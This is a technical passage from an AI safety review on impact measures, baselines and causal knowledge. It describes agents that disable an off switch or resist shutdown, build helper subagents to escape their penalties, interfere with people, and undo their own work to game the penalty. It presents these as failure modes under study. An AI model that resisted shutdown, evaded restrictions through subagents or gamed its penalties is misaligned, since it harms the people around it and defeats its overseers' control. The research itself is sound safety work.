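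## Choosing what an agent's effects are compared with

When a robot shares a room with people, an impact measure has to separate the robot's changes from theirs. It does this by comparing the room's state with a baseline, a causal estimate of what would have happened if the robot had not acted.

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. Let s₀ be the starting state, aₜ the agent's action at time t and ∅, as before, doing nothing. The baseline state s′ₜ can be:

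- **Starting state:** s₀, whatever the time.
- **Inaction:** the state at time t under do(a₀ = ∅, …, aₜ₋₁ = ∅), as if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the state at time t under do(aₜ₋₁ = ∅), beginning from the state sₜ₋₁ that the agent really reached, as if it had skipped only its last action.

Suppose a robot moves a chair at 9:05, Alice drinks her coffee at 9:10, and the robot is standing still at 9:15. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot's penalty at 9:15 covers both the chair and the coffee. With the inaction baseline, the penalty covers only the chair, because Alice would have drunk her coffee anyway. With the stepwise inaction baseline, there is no penalty at 9:15, because the robot was already penalized for the chair at 9:05.

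Comparing with the starting state correctly identifies the agent's effects only if nothing changes by itself. The inaction baseline requires what Naiff and Goel call counterfactual reasoning, because it describes a past in which the agent did nothing, when in fact it acted. An agent that is still choosing its next action has the easier task of predicting what will happen if it acts and if it doesn't.

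### Preventing other people's changes

An agent whose baseline is the starting state loses reward when people change things, so it has an incentive to stop them. Researchers call this interference, or clinginess. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. If the customer eats the sushi, the agent can never again reach any state that contains it. A penalty for lost reachability therefore gives the agent an incentive to take the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it.

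The penalty on changed cells in SafeLife had the same flaw, which is why it worked badly on boards where new cells kept appearing. Krakovna and colleagues also expect interference from the method of Shah and colleagues, which treats the room's initial state as evidence of what people want.

### Undoing the task

The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But it gives the agent an incentive to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. The agent can avoid this continuing deviation by collecting the reward,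 then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

Suppose the penalty for the deviation is 1 unit per step and 15 steps remain. The agent would lose 15 units by leaving the vase safe but almost nothing by putting it back, and it would still keep the 50. It would put the vase back even if the penalty were only a hundredth as large, provided that it lost nothing by doing so.

Offsetting can do more harm the longer the agent waits. Naiff and Goel point out that people may have made decisions based on a change the agent made long ago. If a robot put up a shelf last year and people now keep their china on it, taking the shelf down would bring the room closer to the baseline but break the china.

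### Effects that come later

Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent once for each change, when it makes the change. Undoing the change later doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no reason to put the rescued vase back. However, the agent can avoid the penalty for delayed effects. Suppose it puts an intact vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. When the agent acts, the vase is whole in both the actual state and the baseline. When the vase breaks, skipping the agent's latest action would not have prevented the break, so the vase is broken in the baseline too.

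The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. The agent makes one such prediction from its actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later time, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues include every later time by replacing the value Vₓ(s) in the value-difference formula with

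RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Vₓ(sₖ),

where sₖ is the state after k steps of doing nothing from s. With γ = 0.9, putting the vase on the belt reduces the rollout value of a whole vase from 1 to 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. If half of all states have a whole vase, as in the vase room, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405. Breaking the vase immediately would cost 0.5.

The forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. A reachability measure would register most of the loss of the vase even without a rollout, because the agent cannot put a falling vase back on its shelf. Rollouts make more difference when the agent could still prevent the damage, as it could with a vase on a slow conveyor belt.

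Even with rollouts, stepwise inaction gives an agent no reason to prevent damage for which it has already been penalized. In an example from the 2020 paper on future tasks by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized for it as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards would save the vase but would not reduce the penalty.

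Suppose the broken vase costs 3 units, closing the door costs 1 unit of time, and we count the breakage once.

| Baseline | Total cost if the door stays open | Total cost if the agent closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 3 | 4 |
| Inaction since the start | 3 | 1 |

The agent with the stepwise baseline leaves the door open. Vika gives a more serious example in which the agent's car has accelerated towards a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. If the agent now does nothing, the car hits the pedestrian. The agent received a penalty for this when it accelerated, and it would probably receive another for stopping, because stopping departs from the new default.

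### When undoing is right

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both offset the agent's earlier actions, but people want the agent to do only the first. Whether people want offsetting depends on the task. The agent opened the door only to get out, but it took the vase off the belt to keep it from breaking.

Vika suggests using the inaction baseline and designing the task reward so that the agent loses reward if it undoes its work. For example, instead of a single reward for removing the vase, the agent would receive 1 at every step the vase is off the belt. If the designer can't write such a reward, Vika suggests restarting the baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a task reward, provided that task rewards are rare. After the agent is rewarded for removing the vase, doing nothing would then mean leaving the vase off the belt. The agent would still need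 rollouts at each restart to account for delayed effects.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore damage in the rewarded states. Some tasks, such as running a factory, are never finished. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

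Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph instead. The agent may undo its effects, except those that the completed task causes. If the task is to take a vase off a belt, completing it causes the vase to survive, so the agent must not undo that effect. If the task is to get to the store, being there does not cause the wind to blow through the open door and knock over a vase, so the agent may close the door. This approach requires a causal graph of the environment and a task with a definite goal. Lindner and colleagues leave other tasks as an open problem.

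Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a stretch of actions and compares it with doing nothing for the same stretch. A plan that included opening and closing the door would incur little penalty. Undesirable offsetting could also occur within the stretch, but the agent would have no incentive to reverse changes from long ago. The penalty would not cover effects that appear after the stretch.

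### Testing the baselines in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also compared versions that penalise only losses with versions that penalise gains too. They compared discounted and undiscounted versions of each measure except attainable utility, whose undiscounted version did not converge reliably. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes in each small grid world, and the results are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as the designer wanted, and 0 means it showed the behaviour the world was built to expose.

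In a third world, after the sushi and the conveyor-belt vase, the agent has to push a box out of its way. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes it to the right and can still move it afterwards. Either push makes the starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. This world tests for insensitivity to magnitude, the failure to distinguish a small irreversible change from a large one. In a fourth world, the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal.

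| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Relative reachability and attainable utility interfere | All succeed | All succeed |
| Vase on a belt | All succeed | Most versions put the vase back | All succeed |
| Box | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails |
| Off switch | No agent disables it | Relative reachability and attainable utility disable it if they penalise only losses | Not tested |

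The versions that failed in the sushi and box worlds scored 0. With the vase on a belt and the inaction baseline, the discounted versions of unreachability and relative reachability also scored 0. The undiscounted versions succeeded if they penalised only losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to offset. With every version that penalised gains as well as losses, the agent put the vase back. With discounted attainable utility and a penalty only on losses, the agent sometimes avoided offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete convergence.

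The combinations that did well in the first three worlds were the stepwise baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility, and the inaction baseline with undiscounted relative reachability. The inaction baseline needs a penalty that counts only losses, and the agent with that penalty disabled the off switch.

Some of the successes are weak evidence for a baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 with the vase on a belt, so these worlds mostly test whether a penalty makes behaviour worse. Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent could never get back to the start, so the penalty was always 1 and had no effect on its choices. In the box world the agent without a penalty scored 0, so success there shows that a penalty prevented damage. But nothing in that world moves by itself, so the starting-state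 and inaction baselines are identical. None of the tests included a case like the open door, where stepwise inaction is expected to fail.

### Keeping future tasks possible

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for remaining able to do future tasks. Each task is to reach one particular state, and its value is that state's discounted reachability. The method averages these values over all possible goal states.

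By itself, this reward causes interference. Future tasks that involve the sushi become impossible once the customer has eaten it, so the agent takes it away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode. When the real agent has reached state s, the reference agent has reached s′. Both then set out for the goal of task i, and the real agent earns the reward only when both have arrived:

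Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))].

Here Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from s to the goal. Suppose γ = 0.9, the real agent is 3 steps from the goal and the reference agent is 5 steps from it. The task is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59, although it would be worth 0.9³ = 0.73 if only the real agent's distance counted. If the reference agent can never reach the goal because the customer has eaten the sushi, the task is worth nothing whatever the real agent does. The baseline filters out tasks that would have been impossible by default.

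Krakovna and colleagues also formally define an incentive to interfere. It exists if some policy earns more than the default policy when the task reward is zero, so that the extra reward is the agent's only reason to act. They prove that their method never creates this incentive in a deterministic environment. The larger of the two arrival times is never smaller than the reference agent's, so no policy can earn more for any future task than the default policy does. They also show that in such environments the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

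The proof does not extend to environments with chance events. Suppose a passer-by knocks over the vase 10% of the time, and a future task needs the vase intact. The agent simulates the reference agent separately, so the chance events in the simulation are independent of the real ones. If the real agent does nothing, both vases survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it moves its vase out of the passer-by's way, the probability rises to 0.9, so it gains by interfering. If both agents faced the same chance events, the probability would be 0.9 either way and the gain would disappear. This can be arranged in a simulator by reusing the same random numbers, but real events can't be rerun to see what the passer-by would have done.

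The experiments compared this method with a reversibility reward, which rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state. In the puzzle "Soko-coin", the agent collects coins and may push two or three boxes into positions from which it cannot retrieve them. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
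|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward failed when the task required an irreversible change, just as an unreachability penalty fails for the robot cook after the first egg. The exact future-tasks method ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. The neural network, which estimates the values, could handle that puzzle but still allowed about a third of the side effects.

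Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight on the extra reward that still let the agent do its task. This is more realistic than the choice in their earlier tests, because a designer can make it without a hidden function that reveals the side effects. However, none of these worlds tests for offsetting, which the method allows because its baseline runs from the start. They recommend that baseline anyway, because with the stepwise baseline the agent would leave the door open.

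### A helper that does the work

If an agent does nothing at some step, its actual state is the same as its stepwise baseline, so the penalty is zero. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes how an agent could exploit this by building a helper, then doing nothing forever while the helper does the task without restrictions. This defeats every deviation measure, even one that tracks billions of features, because the two states being compared are always the same.

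The agent must also avoid a large penalty while building the helper. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives an example in which a robot earns reward when any robot reaches a blue button and is penalized for changes in its own ability to get a red button pressed. The robot assembles a helper from parts lying nearby, programs it to stand still for two turns and then act freely, and attaches its legs last. None of these steps changes how soon the original robot could reach the red button, so building the helper incurs no penalty.

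Rollouts make it harder for an agent to avoid a penalty by building a helper. In the discussion of the first post, Krakovna replies that a rollout can include what the helper does later, in which case the agent is penalized for those effects when it activates the helper. A designer could also choose auxiliary rewards that a helper would be bound to affect. The reply to this is that the penalty for building the helper has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job directly. For example, if a job takes 20 steps and each adds 1 unit of penalty, an agent that can build a helper for a penalty of 5 units reduces its total penalty by 15.

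An inaction baseline that runs from the start describes a world in which nobody built the helper, so the helper's effects still show up as differences from the baseline. A feature count would therefore still penalise them, but a limit on the agent's own gains in ability would not.

An agent may not need a helper to reduce this kind of penalty. The penalty depends on what the agent could do, so the agent can reduce it by restricting itself. If the robot disables its own ability to turn, it can walk straight past the red button without becoming more able to press it.

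### Doing nothing at speed

Unlike a cleaning robot, which can stop where it is, the driver of a moving car cannot safely do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing, the stepwise baseline, would lead to a crash at every moment. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too. With rollouts, if the measure penalises gains as well as losses, the agent may also receive a penalty each time it turns the wheel to stay on the road.

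Starting the comparison earlier does not always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over a car that a person is already driving, so doing nothing from the first step would also end in a crash. Rollouts have a similar problem with any action that needs a follow-up. A robot that jumps must prepare to land, but in the rollout it does nothing after leaving the ground.

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the agent's effects with a world in which nobody ever switches it on. This avoids the crash, because the car would be parked or under someone else's control. That world can differ from one in which the agent is on but idle, because a machine can affect its surroundings just by being there, as when a robot standing still in a doorway blocks it.

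An agent's effects can also be compared with those of a default policy that is safe for its task, such as following the road when driving. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a policy is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues add that writing one takes time and expert knowledge and is not always feasible. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a simple policy that represents normal behaviour and using it as the default. He also considers comparing each new state with the current one, but expects an agent that uses this comparison to resist being switched off. The agent is on now and could stay on, so allowing a shutdown would count as a large change.

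Vika stresses in the same discussion that a baseline describes what happens by default, which may differ from what ought to happen. Its purpose is to exclude effects the agent did not cause. Under an inaction baseline, an agent that lets a stranger's vase fall has no impact, even if it should have caught the vase. If a designer instead uses a safe driving policy as the baseline, the agent is penalized for departing from good driving, including by failing to brake.

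### People who react to the agent

People's actions may depend on what the agent does. Suppose a robot cleans the dining room, so Alice decides to invite friends to dinner, and a guest breaks a glass. If the robot had done nothing, there would have been no dinner and the glass would be whole. Under either inaction baseline, the robot can therefore receive a penalty for the broken glass, provided that the stepwise baseline includes a long enough rollout. The robot could avoid the penalty by leaving the room dirty or locking Alice out.

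The designer might instead hold people's actions fixed. Write h(a) for what people do when the robot takes action a, and Y for the outcome. The two comparisons are then

Y(a, h(a)) with Y(∅, h(∅)), and

Y(a, h(a)) with Y(∅, h(a)).

The upper line lets Alice's choice change when the robot does nothing. In the lower line she holds the dinner in both cases, so the robot gets no penalty for the glass. But it also would get no penalty for persuading Alice to smash the vase herself, because she smashes it in both cases. An agent could cause any amount of damage this way, as long as people carried it out. Sometimes the fixed action is impossible. If the robot hands Alice a vase and she drops it, she cannot drop the same vase in a world where she never received it.

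A causal model can calculate either comparison, but the designer has to decide which reactions to count. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* asks who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, and notes that the answer depends on many things, including Carl's age. Another reply calls responsibility a red herring in measuring impact. That position is easier to defend if the goal is to stop an agent from gaining a dangerous amount of power. But a household robot that shares a room with people needs some way to distinguish the reactions it is allowed to provoke from those it isn't.

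### What each baseline requires an agent to predict

Every comparison except the one with the starting state involves events that did not happen. Krakovna points out that an agent needs a simulation or a causal model of its environment to compute an inaction baseline.

| Baseline | What the agent must know |
|---|---|
| Starting state | What the environment was like at the start |
| Inaction | Everything that would have happened since the start without its actions, including what other people would have done, and how much time has passed |
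| Stepwise inaction | What one step of doing nothing leads to from each state |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | What many such steps in a row lead to |

These requirements add to those of the deviation measure, such as knowing which states the agent can still reach. Vika describes the model used for inaction rollouts as partial, because it only has to predict what happens when the agent does nothing. If the rollouts follow the agent's own policy instead, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, the agent needs a complete model that also covers its other actions.

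In the crossed gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what happens when it does nothing. In their later work on future tasks, the agent learned this from experience, and assumed that the state would stay the same in any state where it had not yet tried doing nothing. The results were similar in their small worlds, where the agent could try doing nothing almost everywhere. In a larger environment, the assumption could bring back interference. An agent that has never watched the conveyor belt without acting would expect the sushi to stay where it is, and would treat the customer's meal as a change it had caused.

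A wrong prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing can also make the penalty too small. Suppose the robot in the vase room learned from records of staff who left a vase alone only when it was already toppling and they could not reach it in time. In those records, doing nothing is usually followed by a breakage, so the robot may predict that its vase would break anyway with probability 0.8. Its expected penalty for walking into the vase then falls from 0.5β to 0.1β, and it takes the detour only if β exceeds 20, rather than 4. The robot underestimates its impact because this prediction is wrong, even though it knows that a collision breaks porcelain and its deviation measure is unchanged.

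## What causal knowledge an agent needs

Errors in an agent's predictions carry over to any impact measure that uses them. If a robot puts the chance of breaking the vase at 0.1, it takes the detour only when the weight β exceeds 40, instead of 4. The threshold is also 40 if the robot knows that the vase will break but wrongly believes it could mend the vase afterwards with probability 0.9, because it then expects to lose only a tenth of the reachability it really loses.

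Raising the weight β does not always make up for such an error. Suppose the detour requires pushing a chair into a corner, a deviation of 0.1. With a correct model, the robot takes the detour at any weight between 5 and 40. A robot that puts the chance of breakage at 0.1 values the direct path at 6 − 0.05β and the detour at 4 − 0.1β. It takes the direct path at every weight up to 120 and stays put above that.

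The robot may also never notice its mistake. If it underestimates the number of steps on a path, it earns less than it expected and can correct the estimate. But if it computes the penalty entirely from its own predictions, it receives no penalty for a breakage it failed to predict.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest is association, written P(y | x), which concerns how likely y is when we observe x. In an example from *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), a shop can learn from its sales data that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The next level is intervention, written P(y | do(x)). The shop cannot tell from sales data alone what would happen if it doubled the price, because customers would react to the new price.

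The highest level is the counterfactual, written P(yₓ | x′, y′). This is the probability that Y would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of asking whether hard braking prevented an accident, after a vehicle braked hard and avoided one.

By the causal hierarchy theorem, answers at one level of Pearl's hierarchy generally do not determine the answers at the next (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, 2021). *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that one can generally find a second causal model that gives the same answers as the true one at the lower level but different answers at the next.

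In the robot's records, 86% of deliveries succeeded with the side door open and 54% with it closed, and the door was open half the time. In one model that fits these records, a hidden supervisor affects both the door and the delivery, and the door has no effect on the delivery. In another, there is no supervisor, the workers open the door at random, and opening it raises the success rate from 54% to 86%. Both models give the same value for every probability the robot could calculate from its records, so more records of the same kind would not help the robot choose between them. But if the robot opens the door itself, deliveries succeed 70% of the time in the first model and 86% in the second.

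Assumptions can let an agent infer the effects of interventions from observed probabilities. For example, a robot can infer how a door affects deliveries if it knows that nothing else affected both. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without any assumptions, observed probabilities never determine all the effects of interventions.

Answering questions about interventions can take much more information than answering questions about observations. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models with n variables in which the information needed to answer every observational question stays fixed as n grows, while the information needed to answer every interventional question grows with n². These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how large the gap is in an ordinary room.

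### Which level each task needs

To predict the effects of its actions, an agent needs interventional knowledge, which the operator's crossings of the vase room did not supply.

Comparing an action with inaction adds a second intervention, do(∅). In the stock-keeping problem of Bareinboim and colleagues, doing nothing means not ordering new goods. In the log, when the store was empty and the manager ordered nothing, it was full the next day only 10% of the time. If an agent decides to order nothing when the store is empty, it is full the next day 82% of the time. The figures differ because unrecorded operating errors influenced both the manager's orders and the next day's stock. An agent that took its inaction baseline from the log would expect the store to stay empty when it would usually fill up. The example is artificial, since the errors occur on 90% of days, but an agent can make the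 same mistake with any log in which people had reasons for doing nothing.

An agent needs only interventional knowledge if the measure compares averages, as attainable utility preservation does, but it needs counterfactual knowledge if the measure compares what happened with what would have happened on the same occasion. Suppose a passer-by knocks over the vase on 10% of days and the robot simulates the baseline independently. Then on 9% of days the real vase will be broken and the simulated one whole, even if the robot does nothing. The robot avoids a penalty for this only if the simulated passer-by does the same thing as the real one, which makes the comparison counterfactual. This extra requirement disappears in a fully deterministic model, where, according to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, the effects of interventions also determine the counterfactuals.

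Judging whether a particular action caused particular damage also requires counterfactual knowledge. Suppose a robot that takes the direct path topples the vase with probability 0.3, and a passer-by independently knocks it over with probability 0.1. The robot goes direct, and later somebody finds the vase broken. The chance of this was 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. A structural causal model gives the chance that the detour would have saved the vase in three steps:

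1. Abduction: use the evidence to update beliefs about the background factors. Given the breakage, the probability that the passer-by hit or would have hit the vase rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.37 = 0.27.
2. Action: replace the equation for the path with "detour".
3. Prediction: work out the result. On the detour the vase breaks only if the passer-by hits it, so it would have survived with probability 0.73.

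This last number is the probability of necessity, and trials alone cannot determine it. In trials, the vase would break 37% of the time when the robot goes direct and 10% of the time when it takes the detour. Those rates also fit a world in which the robot's presence keeps passers-by away and the robot breaks the vase only on days when the vase would otherwise have survived. In that world, the detour would have saved every vase that broke on the direct path. The trials therefore show only that the probability is between 0.73 and 1.

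An action can also be part of a cause without being necessary for the effect. If lightning would have burned the forest anyway, the arsonist's match was not necessary, but the modified Halpern-Pearl definition still counts it as part of the cause. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes, Halpern and Pearl define causes relative to a causal model and a context. Two people with different models can therefore disagree about who broke the vase even if they agree on everything anyone saw.

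### Equal results and unequal harm

Two actions can have the same average results and still differ in how much harm they do. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients.

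| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 800 | 800 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 100 |

Both treatments save 300 more people than doing nothing. A doctor who considers only the recovery rate has no reason to choose between them, but Treatment 2 kills 100 people who would have lived without it. A trial would not reveal this difference, because it would record 80% survival for each treatment and 50% without one. Given those figures, either treatment could kill anywhere from 0 to 200 of every 1,000 patients who receive it and would have lived without it.

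Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action a that led to outcome y as

h = E[max(0, U(ā, Y*) − U(a, y))],

where ā is a default action, such as giving no treatment, and Y* is the outcome the patient would have had under it. The expectation uses everything known about the patient, including the actual outcome. The agent then maximises U − λh. This has the same form as a reward with an impact penalty, with the default action as the baseline. It differs in using a person's utility U, so a change that nobody minds costs nothing.

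The same distinction matters for side effects. Suppose one robot never touches the vase, and a passer-by breaks it on 10% of days. A second robot shields the vase from passers-by but accidentally breaks it on 10% of days, independently of what the passer-by would have done. The vase survives equally often with either robot, so a measure that compares the average outcome with that of inaction penalises neither. Yet on 9% of days the second robot breaks a vase that would have survived if the robot had done nothing. Owners who care only about how many vases are left will be indifferent, but those who mind what their robot breaks will prefer the first.

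An agent that cannot make this distinction may try to suppress changes it did not cause. In another example from the paper, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can scale the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment. A risk-averse assistant, which loses reward for variance in the return, never makes the certain trade and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. Its objective penalizes ordinary market swings as though the assistant had caused them, much as an impact measure with a starting-state baseline penalizes the agent when the customer eats the sushi. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone and never reduces Alice's expected return.

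Richens and colleagues applied their measure of harm to a model of how patients respond to different doses of the drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. Lowering the dose from the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit. These figures depend on the model's assumption about which random influences on a patient would have been the same at another dose, and the trial data cannot confirm that assumption.

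A designer could get the same behaviour by penalising deaths under Treatment 2 more heavily, but only until conditions change. If a new strain of the disease made Treatment 1 the treatment that kills people who would otherwise have recovered, the extra penalty would steer the agent towards it. Richens and colleagues prove this more generally for factual objectives, which depend only on the context, the action and the outcome. For any such objective, some change in how outcomes arise will lead an agent maximising it to choose needlessly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains afterwards. The proof assumes that the person's preferences depend to some extent on outcomes and that there are at least two alternatives to the default.

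This result also applies to penalties learned from people's feedback, if they depend only on what the agent did and what followed. But it shows only that a bad change exists, not how likely one is. Redesigning the objective after each change might also be easier than obtaining counterfactual knowledge. Not everyone accepts this definition of harm. In simple deterministic cases, a later causal definition counts an action as harmful only if the person fares worse than some default value and every other available action would have been better for them. Richens and colleagues reply that this later definition classifies harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute in all but simple models.

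### What adapting to change requires

If capable agents had to learn accurate causal models anyway, designers could use those models to compute impact or harm. Two theorems appear to show that capable agents do have to learn such models.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe tasks with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decisions and utility. They consider an agent that still chooses well after changes to its environment. The changes are local interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value or transform its value without reference to other variables, and random mixtures of these. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices are enough to recover the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects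 its utility. If the agent chooses slightly worse than optimally, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with the correct causal model can find the best policy after any such change.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment, because an agent with one option that is always best has nothing to learn.
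- The agent's decision must not affect any variable that goes on to affect its utility.
- Whoever reconstructs the model must know the utility function.
- The result holds for almost all environments. Exceptions include those in which a variable affects how widely the utility varies but not its average.

The idea of the proof is to find the point at which the agent is indifferent between two choices. Suppose a robot has to wait for a courier at either the side door or the loading bay, and earns 1 if it picks the right place. Where it waits does not affect where the courier goes. We want to know p, the chance that the courier comes to the side door when it rains. We tell the robot that with probability q somebody will make it rain, and otherwise somebody will send the courier to the loading bay. The side door is the better choice when

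qp > q(1 − p) + (1 − q), that is, when q > 1/(2p).

If the robot switches to the side door at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. We can repeat this for dry weather, sending the courier to the side door in the alternative case if necessary. If the probability for dry weather is 0.3, the weather affects which door couriers use. We can infer all this from the robot's choices, without asking it to report a probability or draw a graph.

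### What reaching many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment the same and vary the goals instead. Their agent can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and for each one it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. From this agent's policy, one can estimate every transition probability P = p(s′ | s, a) with an error of at most

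√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 101, δ = 0.5 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. For agents that rarely fail, the estimate improves faster as n grows than this formula indicates. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must see the full state.

The proof again offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door sometimes sticks. We could ask a robot either to turn left and then open the door at most k times in 100 tries, or to turn right and then open it more than k times. A capable robot picks whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If it changes its choice when k is around 70, the door opens on about 70% of tries.

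Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents could handle longer sequences.

### What the theorems cover

Neither theorem guarantees that an agent knows about a vase that doesn't affect its reward. The 2024 theorem covers only the causes of the agent's utility. In the vase room with the original reward, the vase's final condition doesn't affect the reward, so a robot can adapt perfectly to every change while wrongly believing that the vase won't break if it falls. One of Richens and Everitt's diagrams includes a variable that the theorem leaves out for this reason. The vase's condition before the crossing may be a cause of utility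 if the robot can see it and respond to it, but a side effect concerns the vase's condition afterwards.

The theorem would still not cover the vase if the reward depended on it. The robot's path would then affect the vase, and the vase would affect the reward, which the assumption about decisions rules out. The proof therefore covers no variable that the agent's decision changes, and every side effect is a change to such a variable. The same assumption excludes ordinary Markov decision processes. Richens and Everitt made the assumption mainly to simplify the proof, so they expect the result to extend to these processes. Even the extended theorem would cover the vase only if it affected the reward, for instance because its shards slowed the robot down.

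The 2025 theorem allows actions to change the environment, and it covers every part of the state, including the vase. But it requires competence at goals that involve the vase, and a robot trained only to cross rooms has never had such goals. It also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes any room where a vase can break and nobody can mend it. In the environments the theorem covers, undiscounted relative reachability would never penalize the agent, because every state stays reachable.

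The error bound is also weak for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.5 as before, the bound for an event of probability 0.001 is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore be good at many long tasks without having learned that one crossing in a thousand starts a fire.

Both theorems are also limited to the effects of interventions. Richens and Everitt suggest that capable agents must have learned causal models that can support formal definitions of concepts such as harm. But the model their theorem recovers answers questions about interventions, and those answers are the same for the two treatments. Telling the treatments apart requires further assumptions about how each outcome comes about. The 2025 theorem recovers even less causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that when two variables change at the same time, an agent can be optimal at every goal without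 knowing which one affects the other.

The theorems are more useful if a designer gives the agent goals that involve the vase. An agent that has learned to protect, move and fetch vases well must have learned a good deal about what happens to them. This is a reason to choose auxiliary goals related to the agent's surroundings over random ones. However, the theorems establish only that the information is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan or to compute a penalty.

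### How much knowledge is enough

An agent's causal model needs to include only the things people care about that its actions could change, and whatever lies on the causal path between its actions and those things. With an inaction baseline, the agent also needs to know how other people and natural processes would affect those things if the agent did nothing. If it learns from other people's records, it also has to account for confounders.

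An agent needs a more accurate causal model when its options are closer in value. In the vase room, the true chance of breakage is 1, and the detour has no lasting effects. The table shows how wrong the robot can be about one of these facts and still take the detour, if it is right about the other.

| Weight β | Believed chance of breakage must exceed | Imagined deviation on the detour must stay below |
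|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
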